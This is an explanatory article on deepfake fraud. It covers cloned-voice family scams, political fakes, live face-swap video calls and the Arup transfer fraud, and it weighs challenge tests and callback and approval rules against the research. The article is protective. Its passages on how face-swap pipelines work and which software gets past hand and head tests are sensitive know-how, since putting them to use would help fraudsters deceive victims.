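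Brightwell could have hung up and called her daughter from her own contact list. Fraudsters can fake the number on an incoming call, but a new call to the daughter's real number would normally reach the daughter's phone. If her daughter didn't answer, Brightwell could have tried a partner, a friend or the police before withdrawing any money, since a real lawyer could have waited ten minutes while she checked.

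The EBA also suggests that families agree on a secret phrase. This would work well against the usual form of the fraud. According to Malinka, attackers almost always play a prepared recording, which is why a "lawyer" or "police officer" soon takes over. The recording can't respond if a relative asks for the phrase. Malinka expects good real-time voice cloning to be widely available within about three years, but even then the caller would have to know the phrase.

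The phrase can fail, though, because the "lawyer" can say that the daughter is too upset to speak, and a frightened parent may accept this or forget to ask. Hanging up works without the caller's cooperation. It is also safer than asking open-ended questions to prolong the conversation, as Barrington and colleagues suggest. A longer conversation may make a clone easier to recognise, but it also gives the fraudster more time to apply pressure.

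Listening for a false voice is a poor substitute for either method. UODO's warning signs include a lack of emotion, and the EBA's include a lack of pauses, although the EBA adds that AI speech can sound very natural. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people short scam-call scripts, half read by AI and half by humans. The listeners relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion, and were right only 37.5% of the time. The study is too small to show that people generally do worse than chance, and it used generic AI voices instead of clones. But it shows how easily a fraudster can imitate these human cues, since the researchers wrote "uh" and "um" into the scripts.

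Families need to agree on a phrase, and on the habit of calling back, before a suspicious call comes. In a video released on 23 December 2025, Chrobok urged viewers to become the "guardian angel" of their home by talking to relatives and warning them about threats. His notes for the video don't mention deepfakes or cloned voices, but a conversation over Christmas would be a good chance to choose a phrase.

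### When the request gives nothing away

Political disinformation often contains no request for money or personal data. In *AI kontra dezinformacja*, Gontarek (2026) recalls a fake recording from November 2023 in which Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, appeared to say that he didn't care about Remembrance Day. Thousands of people believed it. Frankiewicz and Adamczyk describe a video in which a supposed employee of a Paris car showroom said that the wife of Ukraine's president had bought a car for almost €4.5 million. The employee didn't exist, and the manufacturer denied the sale.

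Chrobok's rule doesn't help much with such fakes, because the viewer only has to believe them and perhaps pass them on for them to work. People have to check the claim itself, and Frankiewicz and Adamczyk recommend comparing several sources and not sharing anything unverified. In the showroom case, even a perfect deepfake detector would have shown only that the video was fake, while the manufacturer's denial addressed the story itself.

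Sometimes the request for money comes later. Frankiewicz and Adamczyk warn about Facebook posts with sentimental AI pictures, such as a lonely woman with a birthday cake, where the poster at first asks only for a like or a kind comment. Once a post is popular, fraudsters can edit it to add a link to a fake charity collection, or write privately to the people who commented. In another case, a French woman who believed she was in a relationship with Brad Pitt sent a fraudster about €800,000, partly for invented customs fees on gifts. The rule still applies when the request arrives, but by then the victim may trust the person making it.

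A request can also look normal. Kohanets reports in *Deepfake “Poroshenko” Tricks Former Polish Leader in Zoom Hoax Orchestrated by Russia* that people claiming to work for Petro Poroshenko, the former president of Ukraine, invited the former Polish president Aleksander Kwaśniewski to an online meeting. Kwaśniewski accepted and spoke to an impostor. A former head of state has no reason to suspect such an invitation, though a call to Poroshenko's office on a known number might have exposed the hoax.

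In August 2025, Chrobok presented a case on *The MattChrobok’s Podcast* that he thought might be the first in the world of someone using AI to try to keep a deposit. People who hold deposits often make honest claims for damage, so a request for money isn't suspicious in itself. Refusing every claim would be unfair, and the person holding the deposit may already have the money. In a rental dispute, the tenant would need evidence about the damage, such as dated photographs from the first and last day, the original image files or an inspection of the supposedly broken item.

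## Can a yawn or a covered face expose a fake on a video call?

Chrobok told PAP that fraudsters now produce some deepfakes live during online conversations. He suggested that someone who doubts a caller ask them to yawn, show the side of their head or cover their face, because the software handles these requests badly.

Wirtualnemedia.pl gives his reasons for two of these tests, but not for showing the side of the head. People rarely post yawns on social media, so the algorithms sometimes get them wrong. Chrobok considers covering the face the best test, because most of these programs must first find the face's characteristic features and fail when they can't. He warned that such methods will become less effective over time.

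Research supports this warning more than it supports his choice of the best test. Covering the face worked very well against older deepfake programs, but some newer ones can handle it. Turning the head has remained more effective, and no published study appears to have tested yawning.

### How a live face swap works

A live face swap replaces a caller's face with another person's during the call. Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022), in *GOTCHA*, describe the main steps, which the software has to repeat at least 15 times a second:

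1. A detector finds the face in the camera picture.
2. Another model marks landmarks on it, such as points around the eyes and mouth, and uses them to line the face up.
3. The face-swapping model generates the target's face with the same expression and at the same angle.
4. The software blends the new face into the fraudster's head, adjusting the skin colour and smoothing the edges.

The finished picture goes to a virtual camera, which Zoom or Teams treats as an ordinary webcam.

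A yawn should cause trouble in the third step if the model was trained on few images of wide-open mouths. Chrobok's reason best fits older programs such as DeepFaceLab, which typically needs about 4,000 varied images of the target, few of which will show a yawn. Some newer programs need only a handful of photos of the target and rely on training with other people's faces, so it matters less whether the target has ever posted a yawn.

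Turning to the side hides many facial landmarks and requires the model to generate an angle that may be rare in its training data. In a preliminary experiment in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023) produced a live fake with negligible distortions as long as the face stayed frontal. Mittal and colleagues trained models on videos of one man or woman looking in a single direction. These models handled other directions poorly, but a model trained on all four directions did well. The test may therefore be weaker when the caller impersonates a politician or executive who has been filmed from every side.

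Chrobok expects a covered face to defeat the first step, face detection. Mittal and colleagues found that face detectors are fairly robust, although covering the eyes does disrupt them. A hand over the face causes more trouble later, because a simple program can't distinguish it from the face and paints the target's features over it. The hand then seems to vanish or melt into the cheek. Some programs prevent this with segmentation, an extra step that marks the hand as an area to leave unchanged.

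### Do the tests still work?

In *DF-Captcha*, Mirsky (2022) proposed testing suspicious callers by asking them to turn their head to an oblique angle or press on their nose.

To measure how well such requests work, Mittal and colleagues filmed 47 people performing eight challenges and turned the recordings into almost 56,000 fakes with three programs. Then 43 viewers judged a selection of real and fake clips, each about ten seconds long, and were right 81.2% of the time. All of them had learned what errors to look for and passed a short test that 17 other recruits failed, so ordinary callers would probably do worse.

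Covering the face was the most revealing kind of challenge. An automatic check found that DeepFaceLab's fakes properly reproduced a hand over the face in only 11% of cases, compared with 98% for head movements. The 98% figure is weak evidence about full profiles, because the check accepted turns of just over ten degrees. The challenges also raised viewers' suspicion scores for genuine videos by 12%, compared with 25% for DeepFaceLab's fakes.

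Mittal and colleagues then spent about three weeks training a better version of DeepFaceLab, with more varied images and a segmentation step. This version resisted many of the challenges, especially covering the face, an early sign of the weakness in Chrobok's favourite test. A sequence of four different challenges still exposed it.

The problem persists with newer programs. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) ran 108 live sessions with six volunteers at Brno University of Technology. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and had their faces swapped for someone else's in the other 72, half with DeepFaceLive and half with FaceFusion. The table shows how well a software detector separated the fakes from genuine clips, on the same scale as in Shykula and colleagues' study, where guessing scores 50%.

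| Request | Chrobok's nearest test | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold still | None | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| Smile, open the mouth or move the eyebrows | Yawning | 87.1% | 92.4% |
| Turn or lean the head | Side of the head | 92.7% | 94.3% |
| Cover an eye, the nose or the mouth | Covering the face | 88.2% | 84.0% |
| Do two things at once, such as covering the mouth while turning | Covering and turning | 93.2% | 86.7% |

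Covering the face made FaceFusion's fakes harder to detect than when the person sat still. This is probably because FaceFusion was running with a mask that keeps hands in front of the false face, but the researchers didn't test it with the mask turned off. The study had only six volunteers, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. The drop in detection when people covered their faces is the clearest difference, but even that is tentative because the study made eight such comparisons.

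The detector's score rose from 87.8% for one requested movement to 98.8% when averaged over a whole series. The complete system, which also required people to finish each movement in time, missed two of the 72 fakes and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions (11%). Someone on an ordinary call has no such detector, so these rates don't show how well a person would spot a fake by eye.

The fakes were also slower. Genuine users typically took 3.1 seconds to pass the system's check, compared with 4.0 seconds for DeepFaceLive and 3.6 for FaceFusion. Software can use a half-second difference, but a person would probably attribute it to the connection.

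The closest movement to a yawn in these studies is opening the mouth, which Firc and colleagues grouped with smiles and eyebrow movements. Together, these movements were not clearly better than holding still at exposing a fake. A real yawn changes the face more, so it might work better. But few people can yawn convincingly on request, and nobody has measured how often a genuine caller's forced yawn would look fake.

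Fraudsters can already buy face-swapping software that works when part of the face is covered. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes a test of Haotian AI, a Chinese program marketed to scammers. On a Microsoft Teams call, a man using the program covered his nose and pinched his cheek, and the reporter's face stayed in place over his own. Chongluadao's *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026), the Vietnamese anti-scam group's translation of the investigation, gives the price as $1,998 a year plus $498 for each custom face. The Brno results are probably relevant to real fraud, because the program contains inswapper, the same face-swapping model that Firc and colleagues used with FaceFusion.

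Haotian AI still made mistakes. The picture warped when the man spread his fingers in front of his face, and his eyes bulged when he brought his fingers close to them. An earlier attempt with a different man, who had a differently shaped face and sat in a dim room, looked terrible. This was one informal test, but it suggests improving Chrobok's advice by asking the caller to move an open hand slowly across the eyes, with fingers apart, and then turn fully to the side.

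Even this version may stop working. After Hong Kong police recommended a hand test, the sellers began advertising that users could cover and pinch their faces without visible flaws, according to Frank on Fraud's *Haotian AI*. Poor picture quality also helps the fraudster. A deepfake researcher wrote in Fortune (2025) that fakes on low-resolution video calls now reliably fool non-experts. A face that slips or a hand that disappears is a good reason to hang up, but a caller who shows no such flaws may still be a fraudster with better software.

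### Could a test have stopped the $25.6 million fraud?

In January 2024 a finance employee in a company's Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee then joined a video meeting in which everyone else was fake, Kong reported in *‘Everyone looked real’*. After the meeting, the employee sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to the fraudsters. Fortune (2024) identifies the company as Arup, the design firm behind the Sydney Opera House.

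The fake colleagues in this case were recordings, although people often cite it as an example of a live deepfake. Police told AFP that the videos involved no dialogue with the victim, according to HKFP's *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to the city's legislature in June 2024, confirms this and adds that the fraudsters ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message.

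In principle, any of Chrobok's tests would have worked, and so would a simple question, because a recording can't respond. But The Standard's *200m lost following CFO's order in meeting* says that the employee gave only a brief self-introduction and had no opportunity to interact. The supposed executives also claimed to be busy. A police inspector explained in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* that fraudsters pose as bosses because staff are reluctant to interrupt them. Staff with that reluctance are even less likely to ask a chief financial officer to yawn.

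The group also made the request seem more credible. Interaktywnie.com's *Pracownik zobaczył dyrektora na ekranie i zrobił przelewy na 25,6 mln dolarów* (2026), relying on an Interpol account, reports that the employee found the confidential transfer unusual but became less suspicious after seeing several familiar people on the call.

Hong Kong police described a similar case from May 2024, in which a fraudster posing as a boss spent nearly 30 minutes on a video call and obtained almost HK$4 million. They believed this fraudster had also played altered footage. The two cases were among only three deepfake frauds that the police had recorded by the end of that month.

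It is hard to say how common deepfake video calls are in Poland. Interaktywnie.com cites a March 2026 survey of 1,026 people who regularly work at a computer, in which 9% said that, on their work equipment, they had encountered someone using a cloned voice or image to pose as a colleague or business partner. The survey comes from the security companies ESET and DAGMA, which have a commercial interest in the threat, and it doesn't separate video calls from voice calls. Since 57% of the respondents didn't know the word "deepfake", some may have misjudged what they encountered.

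### Payment rules that don't depend on spotting a fake

The Arup fraud came to light when the employee contacted the British headquarters after making 15 transfers. Contacting headquarters before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss, however good the video was, and the employee wouldn't have had to challenge anyone during the meeting.

Advice available in Polish recommends making this check routine. OUCH! (2024), a security newsletter, tells staff who get a suspicious call from a manager to hang up and ring the manager's usual number. In the training slides *Wpływ AI na relacje*, Pawlak (2025) recommends calling back on a number stored in the company's own system and having a second person approve any transfer above a set amount. The callback number mustn't come from the suspicious message or call. The EBA advises people to look up a company themselves, for instance in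 a trusted business register.

Chrobok doesn't appear to have recommended either procedure to firms. In the PAP interview he gives individuals ways to test a caller and doesn't discuss how companies approve payments. His general advice to judge the request would have helped the Arup employee, but an employee can't ignore a manager's instruction the way they could ignore an investment ad. Calling back lets the employee check the instruction without refusing it.

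A second approval is only useful if the second person checks independently. At Arup, the fraudsters also contacted other Hong Kong staff through WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. If one of those employees had been the second approver, the same fake executive might have persuaded them to confirm the transfer. The approver therefore needs to call the real executive.

Arup's 15 transfers averaged about $1.7 million, which would exceed almost any sensible limit for requiring a second approval. A more careful fraudster could split a smaller sum into payments just below the limit, so the limit should apply to the total sent to new accounts over several days. The approval rule also has to cover confidential deals and orders from the chief executive, because the fraudsters at Arup used secrecy and rank to discourage questions.
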